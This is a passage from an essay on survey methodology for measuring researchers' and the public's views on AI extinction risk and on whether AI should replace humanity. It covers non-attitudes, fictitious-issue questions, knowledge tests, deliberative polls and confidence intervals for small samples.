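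The complaint about dwelling on risk is harder to assess. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. That reduces the worry that the order of the questions frightened people, but the answers were still quick guesses rather than careful analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objected that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. The version of the question about losing control came closest to doing so, and it received the highest estimates.

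Other researchers may also have refused to take part, as Dietterich did. If many ignore such surveys because they find talk of extinction silly, the people who answer will be more worried than the field as a whole. AI Impacts replies that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit in disgust partway through. Its best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject did not produce that figure.

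People like Dietterich are not in the data, but we can estimate how much they could matter. A tiny informal poll suggested to AI Impacts that about 10% of non-respondents had stayed away for reasons connected with their opinions. Since 85% of those invited did not respond, that would be 8.5% of everyone invited. Suppose all of them would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents would have answered as the respondents did. If the respondents' answers are ranked from lowest to highest, the true median would then be about 45% of the way up instead of halfway. AI Impacts reports that the answer there is still 5%.

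For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a nearly identical question. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5%. Slight differences in wording, the use of ranges instead of written numbers, and more than two years of AI progress may explain some of the difference. But much of it probably arose because respondents had chosen to attend an event about existential risk. The AI Impacts survey may also have some selection bias of this kind, but surely far less.

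A survey about replacement could not rely on the same defence, because adding or removing a few unusual people hardly changes a median but can greatly change a small percentage. Suppose 2% of the 2,778 respondents, or 56 people, had favoured replacement. If no non-respondent agreed with them, the true share among the 18,459 people invited would be 0.3%. If supporters had been half as likely as their colleagues to respond, it would be about 4%. A 15% response rate is respectable for a survey of this size, but it would be too low to show whether supporters were very rare or a sizeable group.

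The choice of conferences also matters. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers in AI ethics tend to focus on harm to people living now, so leaving them out could well inflate support for replacement. Mitchell also suspected that junior people were more likely to respond because they get less email.

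### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In June and July 2024 the team instead asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

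A UCL team took names from recent AI papers in a large online archive and emailed a random selection of 99,516 authors. Their analysis covers 4,260 people, about three-quarters of whom worked at universities or research organizations. The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The people they analysed make up about 4% of those invited. AI Impacts has criticized this low figure and the exclusion of a fifth of the completed surveys. The team paid nobody to take part.

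Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). The team presents this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and policy.

It is compatible with the AI Impacts result. Suppose every researcher thought that AI had a 5% chance of wiping out humanity and was certain to flood the internet with lies. The median probability of extinction would be 5%, but quite possibly nobody would name extinction as their greatest worry. The surveys agree where they overlap. AI Impacts also asked how much concern eleven problems deserved, and the spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

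The 3% also depends on how the team categorized the answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists all the categories. Existential risk accounts for 3.4% of answers, but other categories cover keeping AI aligned with human values or under control (4.0%), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), and disempowerment (1.0%). Together these make up at most 10.4% of answers, since one answer could belong to as many as three categories. Some of the people in the additional categories were not worried about anything like extinction, but "3%" and "up to 10%" are both fair summaries of the same answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that the lower figure is not a complete summary.

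The UCL question asked about worries, so it was a poor way to find people who would welcome replacement. One percent of respondents worried most that progress in AI would stall, but they may want progress for many other reasons. An open question about hopes would work better, such as "What is the best thing that AI could lead to in the very long run?" Anyone who, unprompted, describes machines inheriting the world almost certainly held that opinion already. The count would be a minimum, because others might agree but not think to write it. Two people should sort the answers independently, since a few dozen doubtful cases could double a result of 1% or 2%.

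The UCL survey supports the suspicion that researchers and the public see AI differently. Only 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of people in a British government survey. Fewer than 1% said that AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year after the British public did, but gaps that large are unlikely to be an accident. *Perception Gaps*, a study of 119 academic experts, also found that experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. It is not known whether the two groups also differ on whether AI should replace humanity.

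### Whether the successor would be conscious

Whether machines can have experiences matters a great deal to people who share Faggella's views. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, is one of the few surveys to ask researchers and the public the same questions about this. In May 2024 the team emailed a random sample of the AI Impacts list, and 582 researchers (6.2% of those who received the invitation) took part. The team also recruited 825 American adults through Prolific.

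AI researchers and the public made similar forecasts about when AI would have subjective experience. The median researcher put the chance that some AI system already had it at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that such a system would never exist, compared with 25% for the public. Researchers should therefore find it easier to accept the premise of a scenario about conscious successors.

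Researchers and the public disagreed more about what to do. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. Among researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed. Two-thirds of researchers also opposed a government ban, compared with 41% of the public. Most researchers are therefore open to creating AI with subjective experience, which a worthy successor would need, while much of the public is not. This openness doesn't imply support for replacing humanity, because someone may want conscious machines as companions or simply object to bans on research.

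Other answers suggest that few people in either group would let such machines take over the world. When respondents were asked what rights an AI should have if they were confident it had subjective experience, both groups gave the least support to autonomy and to civil and political rights such as voting. Someone who would deny a conscious machine the vote probably doesn't want it to govern everyone. However, the question was about machines living alongside humans, and a successionist could argue that political rights matter less once no humans are left to compete with.

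Both groups were also unsure whether we could recognize a conscious machine, with a median estimate in each of a 60% chance that we could. This should trouble supporters of a worthy successor most, because humanity could not undo the mistake of making way for machines that feel nothing. Most people in both groups gave high ratings to the expertise of technical AI researchers, neuroscientists and psychologists, and AI ethics researchers for judging whether a machine is conscious. Dreksler's team recommends surveying philosophers of mind and neuroscientists next, along with the people who build the most advanced systems, whom a list of conference authors may represent poorly.

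### Asking researchers about replacement itself

No widely noticed survey has asked AI researchers directly whether replacement would be acceptable. The closest questions are about whether and when to build very capable AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), Field (2025) asked AI experts when "we should build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a human across most tasks). The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Only "never" is informative about replacement, because anyone who sincerely chooses it should also reject an AI successor.

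O'Donovan and colleagues mention a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 23% prioritized the direct pursuit of AGI over designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. The figure describes research priorities, but it could easily be misused as evidence that a quarter of the field is indifferent to what happens to humans.

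Without a survey, people rely on impressions, such as those of Sun, Teslo and the guests at Faggella's symposium. These are only anecdotal evidence of how common the view is. A well-connected researcher's estimate that a tenth of her colleagues hold it would also be anecdotal, because she meets people from particular laboratories and parties and remembers the startling conversations best.

A survey of researchers could start from a list like AI Impacts's, with the ethics conferences added. If it also drew 2,778 responses, about 555 people would read each of the five versions of the replacement scenario. When around 5% approve, chance could make two versions differ by about 2.6 percentage points, so the survey could detect a rise from 5% to 8%, which a poll of 1,000 people would probably miss. The public should get the same versions in the same months, because if researchers were compared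 with an older poll of the public, a gap between the two groups could partly reflect a change in opinion over time.

The surveyor should sample employees of the leading AI companies separately, because their views may matter most and many of them publish little. No outsider has a complete list of these employees, and one who would accept human extinction might not want to say so in a survey that her employer could see. The surveyor should not collect names or publish results for groups so small that colleagues could guess who gave which answer. She could ask a company to send the invitation to all its staff, but the company would then know about the question in advance and could refuse to send it if it didn't want the answer known.

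## Testing and supplying knowledge: how informed respondents must be

Richard Sutton and his critics could each dismiss an unwelcome survey result by saying that the respondents had never thought about AI replacing humanity. Either might be right, because people answer survey questions about matters they have never considered, and even about things that do not exist. A surveyor can test what respondents know or teach them before they answer, but either way someone has to decide how much knowledge is enough.

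### Opinions made up on the spot

The idea that many survey answers are made up comes largely from the political scientist Philip Converse. He studied Americans who had answered the same questions about public policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by flipping a coin.

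Converse thought that some respondents probably had a firm opinion, which they kept, while the rest had none and picked a side at random each time. These random picks are called non-attitudes. He thought it less likely that people had changed their minds, because the overall results hardly moved, so about as many people would have had to switch in one direction as in the other. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart, although people had had twice as long to change their minds.

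If this is right, we can estimate the share *s* of people who had a real opinion. Those people all repeat their answer, and half of the others repeat theirs by chance, so the share who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting that equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3, so about 70% of the people who took a side on a typical question would have had no opinion about it.

Converse also tested his explanation. If it was right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. He found almost exactly this for a question about whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. The results for other questions fit less closely, and he supposed that a few people really had changed their minds about those.

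Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviews the long argument that followed. Several critics reanalysed the same interviews and blamed the questions rather than the respondents, since a person with a steady but moderate view may answer a vague question either way. Smith concludes that many people do make up answers, but he doubts that there is a sharp line between having an attitude and having none, since many people fall somewhere in between.

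Most people are probably somewhere between having a settled view on replacement and having none. They have never asked themselves whether AI should inherit the world, but they have feelings about machines, God, their grandchildren and the state of humanity, and they will use these to answer. Their answers are more than noise, but rewording the question could easily change them.

### A law that never existed

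In 1978 George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether they agreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist, should be repealed. Other pollsters have since repeated the experiment, according to Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* (2017), HuffPost's *Beware* and Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*

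| Who asked | What the question offered or added | Gave an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop and colleagues, Cincinnati area | No "don't know" option | 33% |
| Bishop and colleagues, a further experiment | No "don't know" option | 24% |
| The same experiment, second version | "Haven't thought much about this issue" | 4% |
| Washington Post, 1995 | Said that President Clinton wanted repeal | 43% |
| YouGov for HuffPost, US, 2013 | "Unsure" | 15% |

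In Britain, Jones reports, 9% wanted to repeal the act and 9% wanted to keep it.

Naming a politician also changed which side people took. When YouGov told Americans that President Obama wanted to repeal the act, 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. A question that begins "Elon Musk says" would probably measure what people think of Musk.

People rarely seem to pick these answers at random. Smith describes an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser on two real but extremely obscure bills, about which 26% to 31% of Americans offered an opinion. One was the Monetary Control Act, a bill to regulate banks. Many respondents apparently thought it was a measure against inflation and supported it because they opposed inflation. A question about an "AI successor" could easily be misread in the same way. Someone who likes her chatbot could think the successor is its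 next version and say she is looking forward to it.

Interest in a subject can make people more likely to invent opinions about it. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, asked Britons about policy issues that did not exist. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, while those who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to. AI enthusiasts may therefore be especially likely to invent a view about replacement. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) point out that if people work out a meaning for an unfamiliar topic, their answer may be a valid opinion about something more general. A yes to "AI should replace humanity" might then be better evidence of enthusiasm for technology than of successionism.

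A surveyor can measure how often respondents make up opinions by asking about an invented treaty, such as the "2019 Lisbon Accord on Machine Succession", and offering "no opinion" as an answer. If 15% of respondents say they want their government to leave the accord, a fair number of the opinions about replacement are probably made up too. The surveyor should tell everyone at the end that the accord is not real.

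She should also offer two ways of not taking sides, one for respondents who have no opinion and one for those who are torn. According to Smith, an explicit "don't know" option typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. But in American election surveys from 1956 and 1960, between a third and two-fifths of those who took no side did so because they were torn, not because they had no opinion. Someone who has read Faggella and his critics and can't decide between them belongs in a different category from someone who has never heard of the idea. Either category may also include a few successionists who don't want to admit their view.

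### Four standards, and how to test them

"Informed" can mean at least four things, and they are roughly in order of difficulty.

**Understanding the scenario.** After the base scenario from earlier, in which people freely have fewer and fewer children, the surveyor could ask:

> In the story you have just read, why are there no humans left?
>
> The AI systems killed them / People chose to have fewer children / A disease killed them / There are still humans

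People who guess will be right a quarter of the time. If a share *k* understood and everyone else guessed, the share of correct answers is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. So if 70% answer correctly, only about 60% understood.

**Knowing the relevant facts.** One possible item is:

> Do scientists have an agreed way to tell whether an AI system is conscious?
>
> Yes / No / Not sure

The answer is no, which matters to anyone whose support depends on the successor being conscious. The surveyor can add an invented term to a list of real ones to catch people who claim to know more than they do. According to UnHerd, Roosmarijn de Geus and Jane Green of Nuffield College, Oxford, asked people which new political parties they had heard of and included some fictitious ones.

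Deciding which facts are relevant is harder. Smith mentions a Gallup poll in which 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, though a third either didn't know whether it was balanced or wrongly thought it was. Many of those opinions seem uninformed. But Smith also imagines a free-market conservative who opposes raising the minimum wage without knowing its current level. Knowing the figure would make no difference to her, because she opposes minimum wages on principle.

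Similarly, someone who thinks that God gave humanity its place in the world doesn't need facts about AI consciousness. It would be fairer to ask people for their main reason first, then test them on the facts it depends on.

**Having met the best arguments on each side.** Here a multiple-choice question is too easy, since people can recognize an argument that they could never have produced. An open question is better:

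> Some people think conscious AI should one day take humanity's place. What is the best reason they could give? What is the best reason against it?

People who hold a view should judge respondents' explanations of it. A successionist would probably reject "they hate humans" as an explanation of successionism, but accept "the machines' lives might be better than ours". A respondent who can explain only her own side fails.

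One test is to ask the original question again a month later and see who gives the same answer. Suppose 40 of 1,000 respondents favour replacement the first time, and 22 of those 40 favour it again. Let *s* be the number who sincerely favour it and *r* the number who choose at random each time among "favour", "oppose" and "unsure". Then *s* + *r*/3 = 40 and *s* + *r*/9 = 22, which gives *r* = 81 and *s* = 13. So 13 of the original 40 sincerely favoured replacement, and 9 of the 22 who repeated that answer did so by chance. This is Converse's reasoning again, and it assumes that nobody changed their mind between the two surveys.

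A respondent can pass a harder test and still fail an easier one. For example, someone who says no to anything that sounds like science fiction will give the same answer every month without understanding the scenario.

### What experts turn out to know

Surveyors may need to test experts' knowledge too. In late 2024 Leo Gao claimed that half the people at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, would not know what "AGI" meant. He then stopped 38 people in the hall at the conference and asked them what the letters stood for, and 63% knew. Wrong answers included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence".

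Even if Gao chose people at random, the sample was so small that the true share could easily have been anywhere from about half to nearly four-fifths. The term "AGI" has also become much better known since, and a researcher could have thought hard about machines that surpass humans without using the abbreviation. Still, many of these researchers would not have understood the first word of a survey question that asked whether "AGI should succeed humanity."

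Field tested familiarity with ideas as well as words. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, along with about 100 doctoral students, some of his own professional contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. The 111 who responded rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. These are the shares who had never heard of each safety concept, or had heard of it and knew nothing more:

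| Concept | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to keep checking and controlling AI that becomes more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

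In the summary at the start of his paper, Field mistakenly writes that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence. The 21% in his results are those who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it.

Respondents who were unfamiliar with AI safety concepts were less worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not having read the research. That is possible, but people who find the risk silly also have little reason to read about it. Part of the gap comes from AI safety researchers, about a tenth of the sample, who knew the terms and strongly rejected the idea that an off switch is enough. These researchers were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning than the other respondents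 were.

Field's list also shows how a knowledge test can favour one side. All four safety terms come from people who worry about losing control of AI. A surveyor who used them to decide who was informed about replacement would mostly select readers of AI safety literature, and someone who had read every successionist essay could fail. A list of successionists' favourite phrases would be just as biased in the other direction.

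Expertise doesn't guarantee consistent answers either. AI Impacts found that researchers' forecasts for full automation differed by almost seventy years depending on whether it asked about tasks or occupations. Converse thought that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would stay on the same side of an issue for two years, but Smith notes that Converse had no repeated interviews with them and inferred this from other evidence. For questions about replacement, nobody seems to have tested experts on any of the four standards.

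Of Field's respondents, 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that we should care about. Faggella's case for a worthy successor depends on that premise, but so does the case for treating an AI well while humans remain in charge.

### What changes when people learn more

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The talk took about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience by phone before and after, and could match both sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people present.

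According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the average probability that 89 respondents gave for extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because respondents chose among broad ranges and the median moved only from one range to the next. Most respondents (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

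| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, which suggests that confidence is a poor sign of being informed. An hour earlier they had known little about the subject, and most of what they now knew came from one speaker.

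The study had no control group, so nobody can say how much of the shift came from the arguments. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour in a room full of worried people, or because they could tell what Soares, one of the study's two authors, hoped to hear. Dozens of others completed only one of the surveys, and those who left early may have been the least impressed. The surveys were also about risk, not whether replacement would be good, but a charismatic successionist speaking to the same newcomers could perhaps have moved them toward welcoming it.

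Field randomly gave each expert one of four texts: a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text the experts read. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the finding is consistent with the Harvard results, in which people who already knew the arguments changed their opinions least.

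Coleman and colleagues tried teaching a way of thinking rather than facts. In March 2023 they randomly assigned 568 Americans to receive either no training or 10 to 15 minutes of training on expected value, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. The trainees practised on examples such as an unlikely but deadly volcanic eruption, and 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told the trainees to apply the method to human extinction.

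They expected trainees to give extinction a higher priority, since even a small chance of losing everyone is a large expected loss. But on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritize issues such as healthcare) to +3 (strongly prioritize reducing extinction risks), the averages were almost identical, at −0.69 with training and −0.68 without. Training did have an unintended effect, which was to lower the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century. That estimate was 5% with training and 12% without.

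Perhaps the trainees could not transfer the method from volcanoes to extinction, or perhaps their priorities had never depended on probabilities. In another of the team's experiments, people lowered the probability of extinction at which they would make it society's top priority, but they did not rank it any higher. If judgments about replacement work the same way, a surveyor could correct every factual error a respondent makes and still get the same answer. That result would be useful because Sutton could no longer attribute her opposition to those errors.

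### Deliberative polls

The most thorough method of supplying knowledge is a deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. The organizers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced reading, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. In a good design, a control group answers both surveys without taking part in the deliberation. If participants' support for a policy rises by ten points and the control group's rises by four, six points are due to the deliberation.

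Nobody appears to have held a deliberation on AI replacing humanity or on extinction from AI. The closest ones are about governing the AI that people already use. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, with 202 participants from around the United States and another 52 from Colorado. They considered proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, and the organizers compared their results with those of control groups.

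In an earlier experiment, Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to study the use of AI in making decisions. Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, reports that participants became more supportive overall after learning about concrete cases. At Harvard, learning more about AI had made people more worried, but that group had learned how AI might kill everyone, while this one learned about particular uses. Learning about AI can therefore make people either more or less favourable to it.

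A deliberative poll would suit the question of replacement in one respect, because it would give participants time to absorb a strange scenario. They could ask what happens to the last humans, or how anyone would know that the machines were happy. Successionists and their opponents would each write part of the reading and check the other side's part for errors. The organizers should also ask again much later, to see whether any changes of mind lasted beyond the weekend of the poll. Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* describes an experiment that followed up with participants a year later, at the midterm elections.

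The main weakness is the small number of participants. Suppose 8% of 200 participants favour replacement after deliberating, compared with 4% of 200 people in the control group. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 4.6 points, which is larger than this 4-point difference, so a real doubling of support could go undetected. Average ratings would help here too, and the organizers should treat what participants say in the discussions as a large part of the result.

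Large deliberative polls are possible but expensive. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* mentions one with more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries, on bullying in virtual worlds.

A cheaper option is to put the arguments in the questionnaire. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey on 79 economic policies that gave respondents arguments for and against. A survey about replacement could present one short paragraph for each side, in random order, and show neither to a randomly chosen third of the sample. Comparing the two groups' answers would show the effect of reading the paragraphs, but not what people would think after a month of arguing about the question with their families.

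### Estimating what an informed public would think

A surveyor can also compare respondents who already know the facts with those who don't, without teaching anyone. Suppose 20% of a sample pass a knowledge test, and 4% of them favour replacement, compared with 12% of the rest. Support in the whole sample is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 12% = 10.4%. The 4% can be taken as the level of support in an informed public only if those who pass resemble everyone else in all other ways that affect their opinion.

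They usually don't. Imagine that the sample has 1,000 people and that those with university degrees are far more likely to pass:

| Group | People | Favour replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, passed | 150 | 3 (2%) |
| No degree, passed | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Degree, failed | 150 | 18 (12%) |
| No degree, failed | 650 | 78 (12%) |

The totals are the same as before, but three-quarters of those who passed have degrees, compared with 30% of the whole sample. To estimate what the public would think if everyone could pass, the surveyor assumes that people who failed would answer like those in their own group who passed. That gives 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%, almost twice the first figure.

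The estimate is also very uncertain, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, because it depends heavily on the five supporters among the 50 people without degrees who passed. And she has adjusted for only one trait. People who pass a test about AI may be more curious or more frightened than others, and she can't adjust for what she didn't measure. Some may have read about AI *because* they were against it, in which case their knowledge doesn't explain their opposition.

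Carelessness alone could produce the whole gap. Someone who clicks at random will usually fail the test, and will favour replacement a third of the time if there are three options. If 27% of those who failed were clicking at random, and the rest favoured replacement at the same 4% rate as those who passed, support among those who failed would be 0.27/3 + 0.73 × 4%, or about 12%, even though knowledge had no effect. Before reporting that informed people reject replacement, the surveyor should remove respondents who failed ordinary attention checks and see whether the gap remains.

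### Whether to set a threshold

There is a good case for counting only respondents who show they understand the question. Someone who thinks "replacement" is about supermarket tills has not expressed a view about the end of humanity, so including her answer does not respect her opinion.

The case for requiring more knowledge is that first reactions can be shallow. Many moral views that now seem obvious once struck most people as absurd, and a successionist may hope that his view will become accepted too. He can fairly ask for the opinion of people who have heard his argument properly. Opponents also have reason to want informed respondents, because early support for an appealing idea may fade once people hear what it involves. The effective altruists whom Schubert and colleagues surveyed had thought about extinction for years, and the wording hardly seemed to affect their answers.

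But those people had chosen to think about extinction and had mostly joined a community that cares about preventing it. Their stable answers don't show what a random person would conclude after the same amount of thought. A threshold that selects people who have studied the subject creates the same selection bias as a poll at Faggella's symposium.

Teaching a random sample avoids this problem but gives power to whoever picks the material. A briefing could describe each claim accurately and still steer people by spending four pages on the joys of digital minds and one on the last human generation. Who backs the poll may matter too. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab runs a forum on AI agents that companies including Microsoft and DoorDash have joined. Their involvement doesn't show that the material is slanted, but if AI companies backed a deliberative poll on replacement, many people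 would refuse to believe the result. One safeguard is to have two teams with opposing views write separate briefings and give each respondent one of the two at random. If the results differ widely between the groups, no single figure can be called "informed opinion".

The objection I find hardest to answer on a successionist's behalf is that everyone who would be replaced has a stake, whatever they know.

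Southern US states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. A test about AI would also exclude some groups more than others, because people with less schooling would fail more often. Yet they would lose as much as anyone else if humanity ended, and a grandmother doesn't need to have heard of instrumental convergence to know whether she wants her grandchildren to have children.

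Consent also requires more understanding than refusal does. A patient who doesn't understand an operation can't properly consent to it, but a surgeon who overrides her refusal because she doesn't understand it seriously wrongs her. By the same reasoning, support for replacement would have to be well informed to count as permission, while opposition would count as refusal without any test. This favours the status quo, as a successionist may complain, but only where the question is whether someone may go ahead. A surveyor who only wants to know how many people hold each view should test supporters and opponents in the same way.

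How much respondents need to know therefore depends on what the survey is for:

| Purpose | What respondents need |
|---|---|
| Comparing versions of a scenario | To understand the version they read |
| Predicting how voters would react to a proposal | To understand the question; voters act on whatever else they know or don't know |
| Counting successionists | To understand the scenario and give the same answer weeks later |
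| Getting technical advice from experts | To understand the scenario and know the facts in their own field |
| Finding out whether the arguments persuade people | To meet all four standards, with a control group that has not heard the arguments |
| Claiming that people consent to replacement | To meet all four standards if they say yes; nothing further if they say no |

For any of these purposes, the surveyor should publish each test together with the results for the whole sample and for those who passed. Otherwise, in the example above, a newspaper could report either 4% or 10.4% support from the same survey, and its readers could not tell that the difference came from a quiz.

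## Judging a published figure: a worked example

Suppose a news site reports that "10% of students think AI should replace humanity". This claim and all the details below are invented. A sceptical reader writes to the lecturer who supplied the figure. The lecturer replies that she asked her class of 40, and four students said yes.

### How far chance could move the figure

The usual margin of error for four out of 40 is 9.3 percentage points, which gives a range of 0.7% to 19.3%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that this kind of interval misses the true share far more often than it should, especially when an opinion is rare. If 0.5% of people hold an opinion, a 95% interval from 591 respondents contains the true share 94.5% of the time. With 592 respondents, it does so only 79.2% of the time, because a sample with exactly one supporter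 now produces an interval that ends just below 0.5%.

For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a very similar alternative. The Wilson interval contains every true share that would make the observed result unsurprising, meaning that the result lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. The textbook method calculates the standard error from the sample's own percentage, whereas Wilson's calculates it from each candidate for the true share. Solving for the highest and lowest candidates gives a formula that appears in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook:

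(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share in the sample (0.1), *n* is the number of students (40), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The calculation is (0.1 + 0.048 ± 0.105)/1.096, so the interval runs from about 4% to 23%.

| Students saying yes | Share | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 0.7% to 19.3% | 4.0% to 23.1% |
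| 3 | 7.5% | −0.7% to 15.7% | 2.6% to 19.9% |
| 2 | 5% | −1.8% to 11.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| 1 | 2.5% | −2.3% to 7.3% | 0.4% to 12.9% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% |

The textbook method gives an impossible negative lower limit for one, two or three supporters. If nobody had said yes, it would imply that no student anywhere holds the view, while Wilson's method would allow for up to almost 9% of students holding it.

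The 4% at the bottom of the lecturer's interval is less reliable than it looks, because readers hear only about results that somebody thought worth reporting. If the true share were 2%, a random group of 40 would contain four or more supporters less than 1% of the time. But if a hundred lecturers each asked such a group, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of them got four or more, and that lecturer might well tell a journalist while the others probably wouldn't.

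### Questions for the lecturer

**What did the four say yes to?** The lecturer had handed out unsigned slips that read "Should AI replace humanity? Yes / No. Why?" One of the four wrote that AI already does most office work better. Another wrote "it's going to happen anyway", and a third gave no reason. The fourth wrote, "If they're conscious and happier than us, I don't see why not."

Only the fourth is clearly a successionist. The first seems to have been thinking about jobs and the second was making a forecast, although either might also welcome replacement. Counting only the fourth gives a share of 2.5%, with a Wilson interval of 0.4% to 12.9%. The lecturer should read the other 36 slips too, since somebody who wrote "No, killing people is wrong" might accept a replacement in which nobody is killed.

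**What had they heard beforehand?** The class had just watched a 20-minute talk by a successionist, and the lecturer planned to discuss objections the following week. Some of the four may have been repeating an argument from the talk that had just impressed them. The talk could also have put off students who had been sympathetic to the idea. The lecturer can't tell which happened, because she didn't ask the question before the talk.

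**Could they refuse, or say "unsure"?** The students had no "unsure" box to tick. At the rates Smith reports, eight to ten of the 40 would have ticked one. Those could have included all four students who said yes, or none of them.

Students could in theory have returned a blank slip. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for American pollsters, says in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) that people may decide freely whether to answer any question. Students are less free to decide when the person collecting the slips also marks their essays. The lecturer could have printed "You may leave this blank" at the top of the slip and put a box by the door for students to return it.

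Nobody knows whether the students would give the same answers a week later. People quite often change their answer to a moral dilemma when they meet it again after a week, usually without reporting that they have reconsidered it. If the lecturer repeated the question and again got four yeses, they could come from four different students, so she needs to match each student's two slips without learning who wrote them. Everyone could write a private code on both slips, such as the last two digits of a friend's phone number followed by the first letter of the street they grew up on.

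**Which population could the class represent?** All 40 students answered, so for the class itself, the 10% who said yes is a figure with no margin of error. But the news site wrote "students", which could mean all students at the university or all students in the world.

These 40 students chose an elective called "Technology and the Human Future", so they may be unusually fond or afraid of AI. As Meng's formula shows, asking next year's class as well would not remove that bias.

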